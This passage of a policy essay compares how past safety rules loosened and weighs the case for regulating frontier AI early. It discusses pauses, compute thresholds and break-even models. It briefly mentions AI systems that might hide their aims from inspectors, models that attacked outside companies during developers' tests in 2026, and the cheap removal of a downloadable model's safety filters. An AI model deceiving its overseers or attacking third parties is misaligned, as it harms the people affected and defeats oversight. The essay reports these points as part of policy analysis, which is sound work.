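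| Clozapine blood tests (1989) | Yes | 9 years | Maker's registry, later health systems | Patients, carers, FDA advisers | Condition of approval | Yes |
| Varenicline warning (2009) | Yes | 7½ years | Makers, in a trial the FDA ordered | Pfizer | Agency order | Yes |
| Rosiglitazone limits (2010) | Yes | 3 years | Duke University | The FDA, which ordered the re-analysis | Agency order | Yes |
| Proof that drugs work (1962) | Yes | 30 years | Little systematic evidence | AIDS patients, later FDA leaders | Statute | Mixed |
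| 60-minute limit for twin-engine airliners (1953) | Yes | 32 years | Airlines and manufacturers | Boeing and airlines | Regulation | Yes |
| Supersonic flight over land (1973) | Proposed | 53 years so far | NASA, Boom Supersonic | The president, manufacturers | Regulation | Mixed |
| 1,500 hours for co-pilots (2010) | No | 16 years so far | University researchers | Regional airlines | Statute | – |
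| Delaney Clause, for saccharin (1958) | Yes | Under 9 months from the announced ban | Nobody | Diabetics and dieters | Statute | No |
| Saccharin warning label (1977) | Yes | 23 years | Cancer researchers | Trade association | Statute | Yes |
| Cyclamate ban (1969) | No | 57 years so far | The maker, federal reviewers | Abbott | Regulation | – |
| Delaney Clause, for pesticides (1958) | Yes | 38 years | National Research Council | Farmers and manufacturers | Statute | Mixed |
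| Limits on four PFAS in water (2024) | Proposed | 2 years so far | Nobody | The EPA, chemical makers | Regulation | No |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines (1976) | Yes | 2½ years | Infection experts, NIH virologists | Scientists | Guidelines | Yes |
| EU law on modified crops (2001) | Yes | 25 years | EU food safety agency | European Commission | Statute | Mixed |
| US reporting duty for AI (2023) | Yes | 15 months | Nobody | The new president | Executive order | No |
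| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Yes | 15 months | Nobody | The governor, later xAI | Statute | No |
| EU duties on high-risk AI (2024) | Yes | 2 years | Nobody | Companies, member states | Statute | No |

Fifteen of the 20 rules loosened. Seven of those changes were based mainly on new evidence about the risk, three had mixed causes, and five were made without new evidence. The median time to loosen was nine years for the first group and 15 months for the last. The gap is partly an artefact, because three of the five are AI rules from 2023 and 2024, which are too recent for a slow change to have happened yet. But Congress acted just as quickly on saccharin in 1977, because a vote or an order takes months rather than the years a large trial takes.

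The evidence was sometimes slow to arrive, as with the varenicline trial. Officials were also sometimes slow to use evidence they had, as with the reliability of jet engines. Regulators relaxed the limit for twin-engine airliners 21 years after they exempted three-engine ones.

### Single products and whole fields

Rules on one product mostly relaxed sooner than the general rules around them. The FDA first eased its restrictions on clozapine, varenicline and rosiglitazone after three to nine years, but its general requirement that drugs be proven effective stood for 30 years before the first large exception. Congress exempted saccharin from the Delaney Clause within months but took 38 years to do the same for pesticides. A single trial can show that varenicline's warning is unnecessary, but not that drug companies in general should have to prove less. A single product also usually has a maker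 with a financial stake in loosening its rules.

Cyclamate fits this pattern worst, because the ban covers only one product yet has lasted 57 years. Unlike the three drugs, cyclamate was off the market, so a narrow rule may be easier to change only while someone still sells the product.

The NIH guidelines are the opposite exception, since they covered a whole field yet loosened in two and a half years. But most of the work used one strain of bacteria, so testing that strain served much the same purpose as a drug trial.

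### Permitted use as a source of evidence

In all seven evidence-led cases, the activity had continued under the rule. The two outright bans, on cyclamate and on supersonic flight over land, have stood for more than 50 years. Continued use often supplied the data needed to loosen the rule, as with clozapine's registry and airlines' reports of engine shutdowns. It also left somebody with a reason to ask for a change, which mattered even where the data came from elsewhere, as with research on reactor accidents.

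Some of the evidence against both bans came from activities they did not cover, NASA's test flights and the use of cyclamate in countries that allow it. But this evidence alone did not change either rule. The FAA acted on NASA's results only after a presidential order, and nobody has put similar pressure on the FDA over cyclamate.

ALARA is the worst fit for this pattern. Employers have measured workers' radiation doses for decades, but the rule has not changed in 55 years. Permitted use is most informative when it produces events that people can easily count, such as engine shutdowns or cases of clozapine's blood disorder. Cancers from low doses are harder to count. The largest studies of them have tended to support the rule's premise, and a rule that the evidence supports should be left alone.

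### Guidance, regulation and statute

The NIH guidelines were the only rule in the table issued as guidance, and they changed fastest in response to evidence. Statutes often took much longer to change, as with the Delaney Clause and Europe's crop law. But legislatures moved quickly when enough people pressed them, or when a requirement had not yet taken effect. Saccharin is the biggest exception to the pattern of slower statutes, because Congress acted to keep it on the market in less time than any agency took to change a rule.

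Guidance can also last a long time. In 1999 the FDA advised blood banks to turn away donors who had spent long periods in Britain, in case they carried the human form of mad cow disease. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of a book with the same title, notes that the agency acted although no study had shown that blood could transmit the disease between people. British doctors later found a few infections spread this way, so the risk was real. The FDA kept its advice about time spent in Britain for 23 years, until 2022.

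A rule's legal form seems to affect why it loosens more than how fast. Of the 15 rules that loosened, an agency or president could change eight without Congress, and the other seven were statutes. Agencies made six of the seven evidence-led changes on their own, and the seventh, the saccharin label, needed a vote in Congress. If the evidence-led changes had fallen at random among the 15 rules, six or more would have been among those eight only about 3% of the time. That figure treats the FDA's three drug restrictions as independent. Counting them as one case raises it to about 9%, so the pattern is suggestive but not firm.

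It would make sense, though, because an agency can ask for a trial, read the result and act on it without winning over a majority of legislators. The same freedom lets officials loosen a rule without evidence, as they did with offshore drilling and the AI reporting requirement.

### Exemptions and lower standards

By main form, the 15 changes were five exemptions, two delays, three weaker requirements and five complete removals. The breadth of the original rule matters more than these counts. All five exemptions were made to broad rules: two to the Delaney Clause and one each to the drug law, the NIH guidelines and Europe's crop law. Four of the five removals concerned a single product or piece of equipment.

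An exemption is easier to win than a change to the whole rule because its supporters need evidence only about the exempted group, and the rule's defenders can keep the rest of it. But the rule goes on producing mistakes outside the exemption, as the Delaney Clause did with food flavourings.

The limit on twin-engine airliners fits the pattern worst, because it was a broad rule and the FAA raised the limit itself. Perhaps the agency could do this without exempting a favoured group because it required more reliable engines in return.

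### Blame, beneficiaries and elections

Dieters and molecular biologists won relief quickly, which fits the prediction that people harmed by a rule can overcome officials' fear of blame if they are organised. The clozapine programme fits that prediction badly, because patients and their carers knew the burden of the blood tests, yet the programme took 36 years to end. Regional airlines are also well organised, but they face well-organised defenders of the 1,500-hour rule.

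Lee's argument about beneficiaries implies that established firms would defend rules that burden their rivals. The table offers little support for this. Boeing, Pfizer, Abbott and the owners of nuclear plants all wanted looser rules. The clearest example of a group defending rules it gains from is the pilots, who are workers rather than firms.

Elections explain more. New presidents began loosening the drilling rule and ended the AI reporting duty, and all three pending proposals in the table followed the change of president in January 2025. An election can also give officials a reason to use evidence they have neglected, as with supersonic flight. There is less evidence that rules loosened because people forgot the disasters behind them. The regulator relaxed the drilling rule only nine years after Deepwater Horizon, and the victims' families have kept the Colgan Air crash in legislators'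 minds for 17 years.

### A random sample of risks

Comparing selected cases can mislead, as a dispute over European and American regulation shows. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the political scientist David Vogel, relied on prominent cases such as genetically modified food to argue that America had been stricter than Europe until about 1990 and that Europe had been stricter since. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, combined case studies with a random sample and found no such general reversal.

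*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier version of the sampling study. The researchers gathered almost 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. The sample ranged from nuclear weapons tests to roller coasters. Two researchers separately scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if they were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. The two then settled their differences by discussion.

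The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to scores they were surer of. Neither differs significantly from zero. The individual risks followed several patterns:

| Pattern, 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout, including 12 with no information | 33 |
| One side always stricter | 20 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| America became relatively stricter | 14 |
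| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Vogel replied that the claim concerned important risks that businesses cause. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) made a preliminary check of the roughly 80 business-caused risks in the sample and found that the five that switched were only 6% of them. It also pointed out that two of the deadliest risks, tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, had moved towards greater American strictness. But the sample gave every risk equal weight, so it could not fully test a claim about the important ones.

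These scores cannot test whether rules only tighten, because they compare America with Europe and do not track how strict either was over time. In seven cases America began stricter and the two ended equal, which could mean that America loosened its rules or that Europe tightened its own. If both had loosened by the same amount, the score would not have changed. The scores also record the rules as enacted, so they would not reflect lax enforcement.

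In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) considered five explanations for why the United States or Europe was stricter: the merits of each case, political systems, public perceptions of risk, trade protection and legal systems. None fully explained the pattern, and strictness depended more on the particular risk than on broad national differences. Wiener and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion, stressing the crises, people and institutions involved in each rule. These findings are a reason to expect exceptions to any pattern in the table.

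The EU's 1985 ban on certain growth hormones for cattle, one of the book's case studies, stayed in place despite an adverse ruling on the evidence. The World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that the EU had not given enough scientific evidence of a health risk, but it had no power to change the rule. According to Fabry and Garbasso, the EU refused to comply and instead accepted American retaliation worth up to about $100 million a year.

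### What happens after a crisis

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Wiener, examines the part of Hanson's argument about rules tightening. It combines essays from economics, psychology and political science with ten historical case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in America, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) report that crises do not always change the rules. They suggest American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. Rules can also change without a crisis, as when Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990.

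Even when governments respond to a disaster, they do not always make rules stricter. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014), a conference talk about the project, listed eight kinds of response. One was tighter standards, and others included new staff, more disclosure, reorganised agencies and research funding. The book's findings imply that *d*, the amount by which a disaster tightens the rules, varies and is sometimes zero, so the upward pressure on rules is weaker than Hanson's argument assumes.

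In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, another talk from the same conference, Balleisen (2014) said that a response is more likely to be substantial than cosmetic when the harm is severe, when there are identifiable victims and villains, and when the government already wanted a reform but could not get it through. Balleisen also noted that the process often takes a decade or more. A new government can therefore take over before the last one has finished, as happened after Deepwater Horizon.

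*Policy Shock* covers loosening much less. Its editors chose crises that had usually led to some change, and Wiener's list of responses did not include loosening. Bennear describes the public mood after a disaster as "policy regret", the belief that officials should have foreseen the problem and fixed it. A needless rule seldom produces similar regret, because there is no single day when everyone can see the damage it does. This fits the slow pace of most evidence-led changes in the table.

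### How the choice of cases matters

The 20 rules in the table are not a random sample either. They are rules that people already argue about, 18 of them are American, and seven involve the FDA's control of food or medicines. Many other rules have never loosened because they work, and few people write histories of those. Wiener and colleagues point out that a careful case study can be right about its own case, but a set of hand-picked cases cannot show how common a pattern is. The table's 15 out of 20 is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a safety rule will loosen.

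A better test would draw rules at random from a long list, as Hammitt and colleagues did with risks, and record whether each change loosened or tightened the rule, and why. Wagner and colleagues' count of revisions came closest, but it didn't separate loosening from tightening.

The most serious gap is the products that a rule stopped early. Cyclamate's history is easy to trace because millions of people drank it before the ban, and its maker spent years trying to bring it back. If a company had abandoned a similar sweetener in the laboratory because of one bad result in rats, no customers would have protested, and probably no one would have petitioned to reverse the decision. Nobody knows how many such products there were. If there were many, the table makes mistaken rules look easier to correct than they are.

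## Whether frontier AI should be regulated early

Histories of older rules suggest how long a mistaken AI rule might last, but not how likely frontier AI is to cause serious harm or how much a government would lose by waiting to find out. Some people also expect AI to depart from the historical pattern. Opponents of early rules fear that a pause would become permanent, while supporters worry that the technology could become impossible to control later. "Early regulation" can mean anything from a duty to publish a safety plan to a ban on training larger models, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

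### Would a pause ever end?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Later that year a group of researchers, forecasters and campaigners debated the idea online. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* that none would defend a pause as simple as the letter's.

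Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause could become indefinite. Governments and scientists had lifted some moratoriums quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA in 1974, but others had become lasting bans, including those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

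The argument is that a pause in AI development would be hard to end. Nobody can yet prove that a new AI system is safe, partly because a capable system might hide its aims from inspectors. A government that waited for proof would keep extending the pause. Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving. Lifting the pause might then allow a sudden jump in capability, which would give officials another reason to keep it.

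The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the 1958 moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty was a separate agreement. But the reasoning about proof fits the long American bans on cyclamate and supersonic flight, which stopped much of the activity that would have produced evidence. A pause would likewise stop much of the work that would produce evidence about larger models, although researchers could still study existing ones.

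Matthew Barnett also argued that countries could not sustain a long pause without something close to a world government, because any country that abandoned it could become enormously rich. This is in tension with the fear that a pause would become permanent, since one so hard to maintain is unlikely to last. Barnett answered that both outcomes are bad, because a failed pause could end in a sudden jump and a lasting one could require oppressive surveillance.

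David Manheim, who favoured pausing until governments had set up a regulator, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but still doubted that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant. Alexander expected any pause to end once people could train a powerful model on a laptop, but pointed out that people a century ago would not have believed California could almost stop building houses.

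Matthew Barnett was open to some early rules, including licences for powerful AI systems and compulsory liability insurance. His argument is therefore a reason to be wary of a pause, but it gives little reason to oppose a disclosure law such as California's SB 53.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Matthew Barnett's most striking example was Germany, which got a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, says the government suspended the seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. An eighth was already off the grid, and none of the eight returned to service. That summer, parliament set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

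A three-month pause did become permanent for those eight reactors, but Germany had begun its retreat from nuclear power by 2002, when an earlier coalition passed a law that banned new plants and limited the lives of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government extended those lives in late 2010, a few months before Fukushima, then reversed itself. Germany tightened, loosened and again tightened its policy within ten years, which fits a contest between political parties better than a ratchet.

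Germany did not base the decision on new evidence about its nuclear plants. In May 2011 the government's expert commission on reactor safety found the plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reports that Merkel had ordered the shutdown without consultation or independent regulatory advice.

The courts ruled the order unlawful too late to reopen the reactors. The state of Hesse had shut the two reactors at Biblis on 18 March 2011, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*, and a state court later found that it had no legal grounds to do so. Germany's highest administrative court rejected Hesse's appeals on 20 December 2013, according to Gärditz's *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, 33 months after an order meant to last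 three. By then the 2011 law had closed the reactors for good, so their owner could hope only for damages.

The only later loosening was small. In October 2022, after Russia had cut gas supplies, the German chancellor let the last three nuclear reactors run until mid-April 2023.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a government can use a short pause to prepare a permanent closure, especially where a large movement already wants one. German campaigners had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s. Opposition to AI is much more recent, and an AI company that kept its staff and chips could resume training far more easily than a utility could restart a neglected reactor.

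### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a broader case for waiting. He argues for "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new technologies by default and governments deal with problems as they appear. As *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes this approach to AI, officials would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Supporters point to the internet, which American governments regulated lightly in the 1990s and American companies came to dominate.

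Thierer's strongest point is that nobody sees the products a precautionary rule prevents. The record of older rules leaves these products out too, and this is its largest gap. But Thierer has accepted precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so much of the disagreement is about whether frontier AI poses that kind of harm.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue that laws on the use of AI can come too late, because companies decide what a model can do before anyone uses it. They give examples of how hard that decision is to undo. Users took nine months to discover that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reasoned better when told to think step by step. A comparable model that anyone could download appeared about two years after GPT-3. Researchers later removed the safety filters from one of Meta's downloadable models using less than $200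 of technical resources.

The break-ins of 2026 strengthen the case for early regulation, since the models attacked outside companies during the developers' own tests. The victims could still turn to existing law, but it had not required the developers to prove beforehand that their tests were secure.

Opponents of early rules also warn that a country that regulates will fall behind China. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If so, dropping safety rules would bring little lasting security. However, a country with a small lead could also lose it during a pause. Abiri adds that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental rules.

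In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether countries must race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay independently, as part of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Suppose a country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has reason to rush too. But if the rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country should also wait. An agreement between two such countries to go slowly could be stable. Carlsmith concedes that this reasoning fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

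### Rules aimed at the wrong target

An early rule can also regulate the wrong thing. The usual example is a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which the EU's AI law and Biden's 2023 executive order both adopted. Anderljung and Korinek supported such thresholds as a first step, but warned that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

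Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why the first proxy was weakening. Lawmakers chose the thresholds when companies improved models mainly through pretraining, where a model learns from a huge collection of text. Few companies could afford the largest runs, and officials could roughly predict what a run of a given size would produce. That changed when developers began to rely on longer reasoning, the shift Leicht described. Caputo adds that the EU's law covers "models", but the danger may increasingly come from the systems built around them.

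Training also becomes more efficient. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A fixed threshold would exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover. It would also cover more ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

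The EU partly addresses the risk of outdated thresholds, because the European Commission can update its compute threshold and can designate a model as a systemic risk regardless of how much compute its training used. Caputo expects the threshold to matter most in practice, since a small office needs a simple way to decide which models to examine. The risk that thresholds will become outdated is a good reason to make them easy to revise, but a weak reason to delay regulation, because a threshold chosen in 2030 would also become outdated unless the technology had stabilized by then.

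### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main problem with waiting to regulate in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

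Leaded petrol is an example. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Public-health scientists objected within a few years, but they could not show what small doses did to the public. By the time researchers linked such doses to damage in children's brains, refineries and engines depended on lead. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and did not finish for road vehicles until 1996.

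The dilemma does not by itself favour early rules, since officials know least about a technology when it is new. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Winter and Bullock draw a similar lesson for AI. They object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risk. They recommend that governments prepare to regulate, so that they can respond well in a wide range of situations. This would avoid many mistaken rules, but a prepared government might still have to pass its first AI law during a crisis.

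### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies Collingridge's worry to frontier AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper, humanity must build an "off switch" for AI development, and probably use it, to avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. *The Closing Window* addresses the narrower question of whether governments could restrain AI if they later wanted to.

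Governments could prevent the training of a dangerous model much more easily than they could contain one that already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while running it may take only a few. The best downloadable models are about one terabyte each, small enough to fit on an ordinary disk, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

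Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away a government's ability to act, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods, release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips scattered too widely to track, society's dependence on AI |
| Possible | 4 | AI companies' political influence, countries' refusal to accept inspections |

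Some of these are under way. Smugglers move chips across borders, and researchers publish ways to train one model across many small sites. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Nobody knows which step would be the last a government could reverse, so Peter Barnett recommends early measures that cost little. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, develop ways to monitor how companies use chips, require reports on what models can do, and talk to China.

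The weak point is the reasoning from an invisible threshold, which would justify acting at any time against almost any technology unless something suggests that the threshold is near. The best evidence here is that models can be copied and dangerous knowledge cannot be unlearned. The argument also supports some rules more than others, since Peter Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit systems based on liability or company reports. It gives some support to Matthew Barnett's fear of surveillance, because a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to limit AI research too, and Peter Barnett suggests that governments might enforce this by regularly interviewing researchers.

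The AI industry could become as hard to change as the technology. Companies and armies will come to rely on AI, investors are paying for data centres because they expect models to keep improving, and developers already lobby against regulation. This applies Lee's account of organised interests to a lack of rules.

As a partial remedy, Peter Barnett suggests letting people keep using existing models, so that restraint would mean giving up less. But early rules can also entrench an industry. Anderljung and Korinek admit that their proposals could leave fewer companies in the market and suggest subsidies for small developers and action against monopolies.

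### Rules written after a disaster

Supporters of early action often add that if governments wait, they will still regulate after a disaster, and more harshly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the related argument that a moratorium officials design for practical reasons is less likely to last too long than one that arises from a political campaign against AI.

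There is limited evidence that rules made after a disaster are hastier and harder to loosen than rules made before one. Germany closed reactors within days of Fukushima, and Congress has kept the 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots that it ordered after the Colgan Air crash. Scientists wrote the recombinant DNA rules before any accident, and the NIH soon relaxed them. But regulators soon loosened the drilling rule that followed Deepwater Horizon, and the ban on cyclamate has lasted even though no disaster preceded it.

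To head off a harsher rule, an early one also has to prevent the disaster or at least satisfy the public afterwards. American reactors already operated under detailed rules before Three Mile Island, and the NRC still added more. California had SB 53 in force before the break-ins of 2026, but within months the state's agencies were recommending much stricter rules, though the existing law may have made that response better informed.

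### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Companies might spend their effort on paperwork that doesn't reduce the real dangers. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, with less public oversight. Development could shift to less cooperative countries, or leap ahead when the pause ended.

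A temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Officials might set a date for resuming, find the risk alarming when that date came, and postpone again. Competition between companies or countries would normally force a decision, so the danger is greatest where one body controls the timing for everyone.

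The more effective a pause in AI development is, the more likely it is to become permanent. A leading company that pauses alone must resume when a rival catches up, so its pause is very unlikely to become permanent, but it may last only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, with more risk that it lasts longer than it should. A well-enforced international ban is the most effective pause and the most likely to become permanent, because it leaves rivals nowhere to continue.

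Several items on the list describe a pause that failed to stop development, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully, not to reject every pause. Bostrom prefers to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers learn most about safety from the actual system. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls such support for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A late pause also depends on a government or company being able to stop at the critical moment, and Peter Barnett thinks that may no longer be possible by then.

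### How long a delay could be worth

Bostrom's preference comes partly from a calculation about people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by curing ageing. Building it at once would lengthen their lives on average if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

Waiting can still be better if the risk falls with time. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrived today, *k* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, *m*₀ today's yearly death rate and *m*₁ the rate after success. Bostrom's best delay, in years, is

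(1/*k*) × ln[*P*(*k* + *m*₀) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

with no delay if the result is negative. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years.

The calculation leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith considers a glaring moral omission. Carlsmith also uses a lower death rate, about 0.75% a year, and adds a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. With these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith expects early safety research to achieve that easily for some years, but not necessarily for decades.

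Carlsmith wants governments to "build the brakes", so that they can slow AI development if the evidence warrants it. Countries already require detailed safety arguments for reactors and airliners, and Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company that might endanger everyone. The regulator would not need to develop AI itself, just as the FAA certifies aircraft without building them.

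Carlsmith is less hopeful about international restraint, and concedes that it could concentrate power, let authoritarian countries gain ground and leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Secret projects would also undermine it. If training kept becoming more efficient at the recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

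Given those figures, a permanent pause is less likely than Matthew Barnett feared, but a pause could also achieve less. Carlsmith agrees with Barnett that demanding formal proof of safety would be a mistake, and would keep weighing a pause's drawbacks against its benefits while it lasted.

### A break-even model

A simple model shows how these disagreements fit together. Let *q* be the chance that an early rule is needed. If it is needed and the government waits, there is a chance *p* that harm *H* occurs during the delay. If it is not needed, it costs *c* a year until repeal, which has a chance *r* of happening in any year. A needless rule then lasts 1/*r* years on average and costs *c*/*r* in total. Ignoring discounting and the cost of a needed rule, acting early is better if

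*q* × *p* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *c*/*r*

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *p* is 0.05, *H* is 1,000 and *c* is 1. The left side is 10 and the right side is 0.8/*r*, so they are equal when *r* is 0.08. Acting early is better if a needless rule would last less than 12.5 years on average. These inputs are only illustrative, and different ones could give a very different answer.

| Assumption | Expected harm from waiting | Break-even *r* | Average life of a needless rule at break-even |
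|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| Rule needed with a chance of 5% | 2.5 | 0.38 | 2.6 years |
| Rule needed with a chance of 50% | 25 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Harm of 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Harm of 10,000 | 100 | 0.008 | 125 years |

The seven rules that loosened mainly because of evidence took about 14 years on average to loosen. With the original inputs, a needless rule lasting that long would cost about 11.5, slightly more than the expected harm of 10, so waiting would be narrowly better. The average is too short because it leaves out rules that never loosened, and a first loosening usually reduces a rule's cost without ending it. But the three AI laws and orders in the same comparison loosened after 18 months on average, which would put the cost at 1.2.

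### What the model leaves out

If politicians repeal rules quickly, they may repeal ones that are still needed. Suppose waiting would delay a rule by five years, and politicians have a 20% chance of repealing any rule at the end of each year, whatever the evidence. A needed rule would be in force for about 67% of those five years on average, so acting early would prevent about 6.7 units of expected harm instead of 10. A needless rule would do 4 units of harm. Acting early is still better here, but by less than the 20% repeal rate alone would suggest.

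The model also assumes that the rule works. If it would prevent only half the harm, the break-even value of *r* doubles to 0.16. A badly designed rule could even cause harm, for example by driving development to a less careful country, and that harm would be added to the right side. For a pause, *c* would include the medical and economic benefits lost each year, so it could be far larger than the cost of complying with a reporting law.

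Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something in the meantime. The formula assumes that by the end of the delay the government knows whether the rule is needed and acts correctly. If it has learned nothing, it faces the same choice again after running the risk for no benefit. An early rule can sometimes produce more information than waiting, as clozapine's compulsory blood tests did, but a ban on training would prevent some of the most useful research.

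Permanent outcomes are another difficulty for the model. Matthew Barnett fears that *r* could be close to zero, which would make the loss from a needless pause enormous. Peter Barnett fears that a government that waits may never get another chance to act, which would make *H* enormous. Someone who assumes either one can get almost any answer from the model, so both fears need evidence about how likely the permanent outcome is.

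Cheaper rules are not always better either. Suppose a reporting duty costs a tenth as much as the rule in the first example. If it prevented as much harm, it would be worth adopting even if it lasted an average of 125 years when it turned out to be unnecessary. But if it also prevented only a tenth as much harm, the break-even point would again be 12.5 years.

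## How to write a rule that can be revised

In the break-even model, acting early looks better the sooner a government drops a rule that turns out to be needless. When legislators write the rule, they can influence how soon that happens by scheduling reviews, setting an end date or letting a regulator change the details. Each of these has failed somewhere, usually because nobody gathered the evidence or nobody had to act on it.

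### Thirty-two initiatives, five survivors

Planned adaptation means committing in advance to re-examine a rule and running a programme to gather the evidence for that review. McCray and colleagues looked at 32 American initiatives for reviewing rules and found that five did both.

The researchers discarded more than half of the initiatives because agencies had never carried them out or had changed only minor matters such as paperwork. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Under some of the other initiatives, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The road-safety regulator published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to revise a rule.

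The five remaining programmes cover air quality, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The two nutrition programmes are closer to scientific advice than to regulation, which leaves three regulatory programmes.

Agencies rarely choose planned adaptation. Some officials told the researchers that they could not afford to re-examine old rules while they were short of money for new ones. An agency that revises a rule can also look weak, and firms may ask why they should obey a rule that it might soon relax. McCray and colleagues suggest that many companies prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing, while campaigners fear being outspent each time a rule comes up for review.

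### Air-quality standards

The best example is the Clean Air Act's requirement to review the national limits on common air pollutants every five years, starting in 1980. Negotiators added it in 1977 while reconciling the House and Senate versions of amendments to the Act. The limits now cover six pollutants, including ozone and fine particles.

EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. EPA staff then set out the options for the limit, and the agency's head decides. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) notes that the courts do not let the agency consider cost when it sets these limits, so a company that wants a looser limit has to argue on health grounds.

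The ozone limit has moved in both directions.

| Year | Limit, in parts per million | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.08 | One hour |
| 1979 | 0.12 | One hour |
| 1997 | 0.08 | Eight hours |
| 2008 | 0.075 | Eight hours |
| 2015 | 0.070 | Eight hours |

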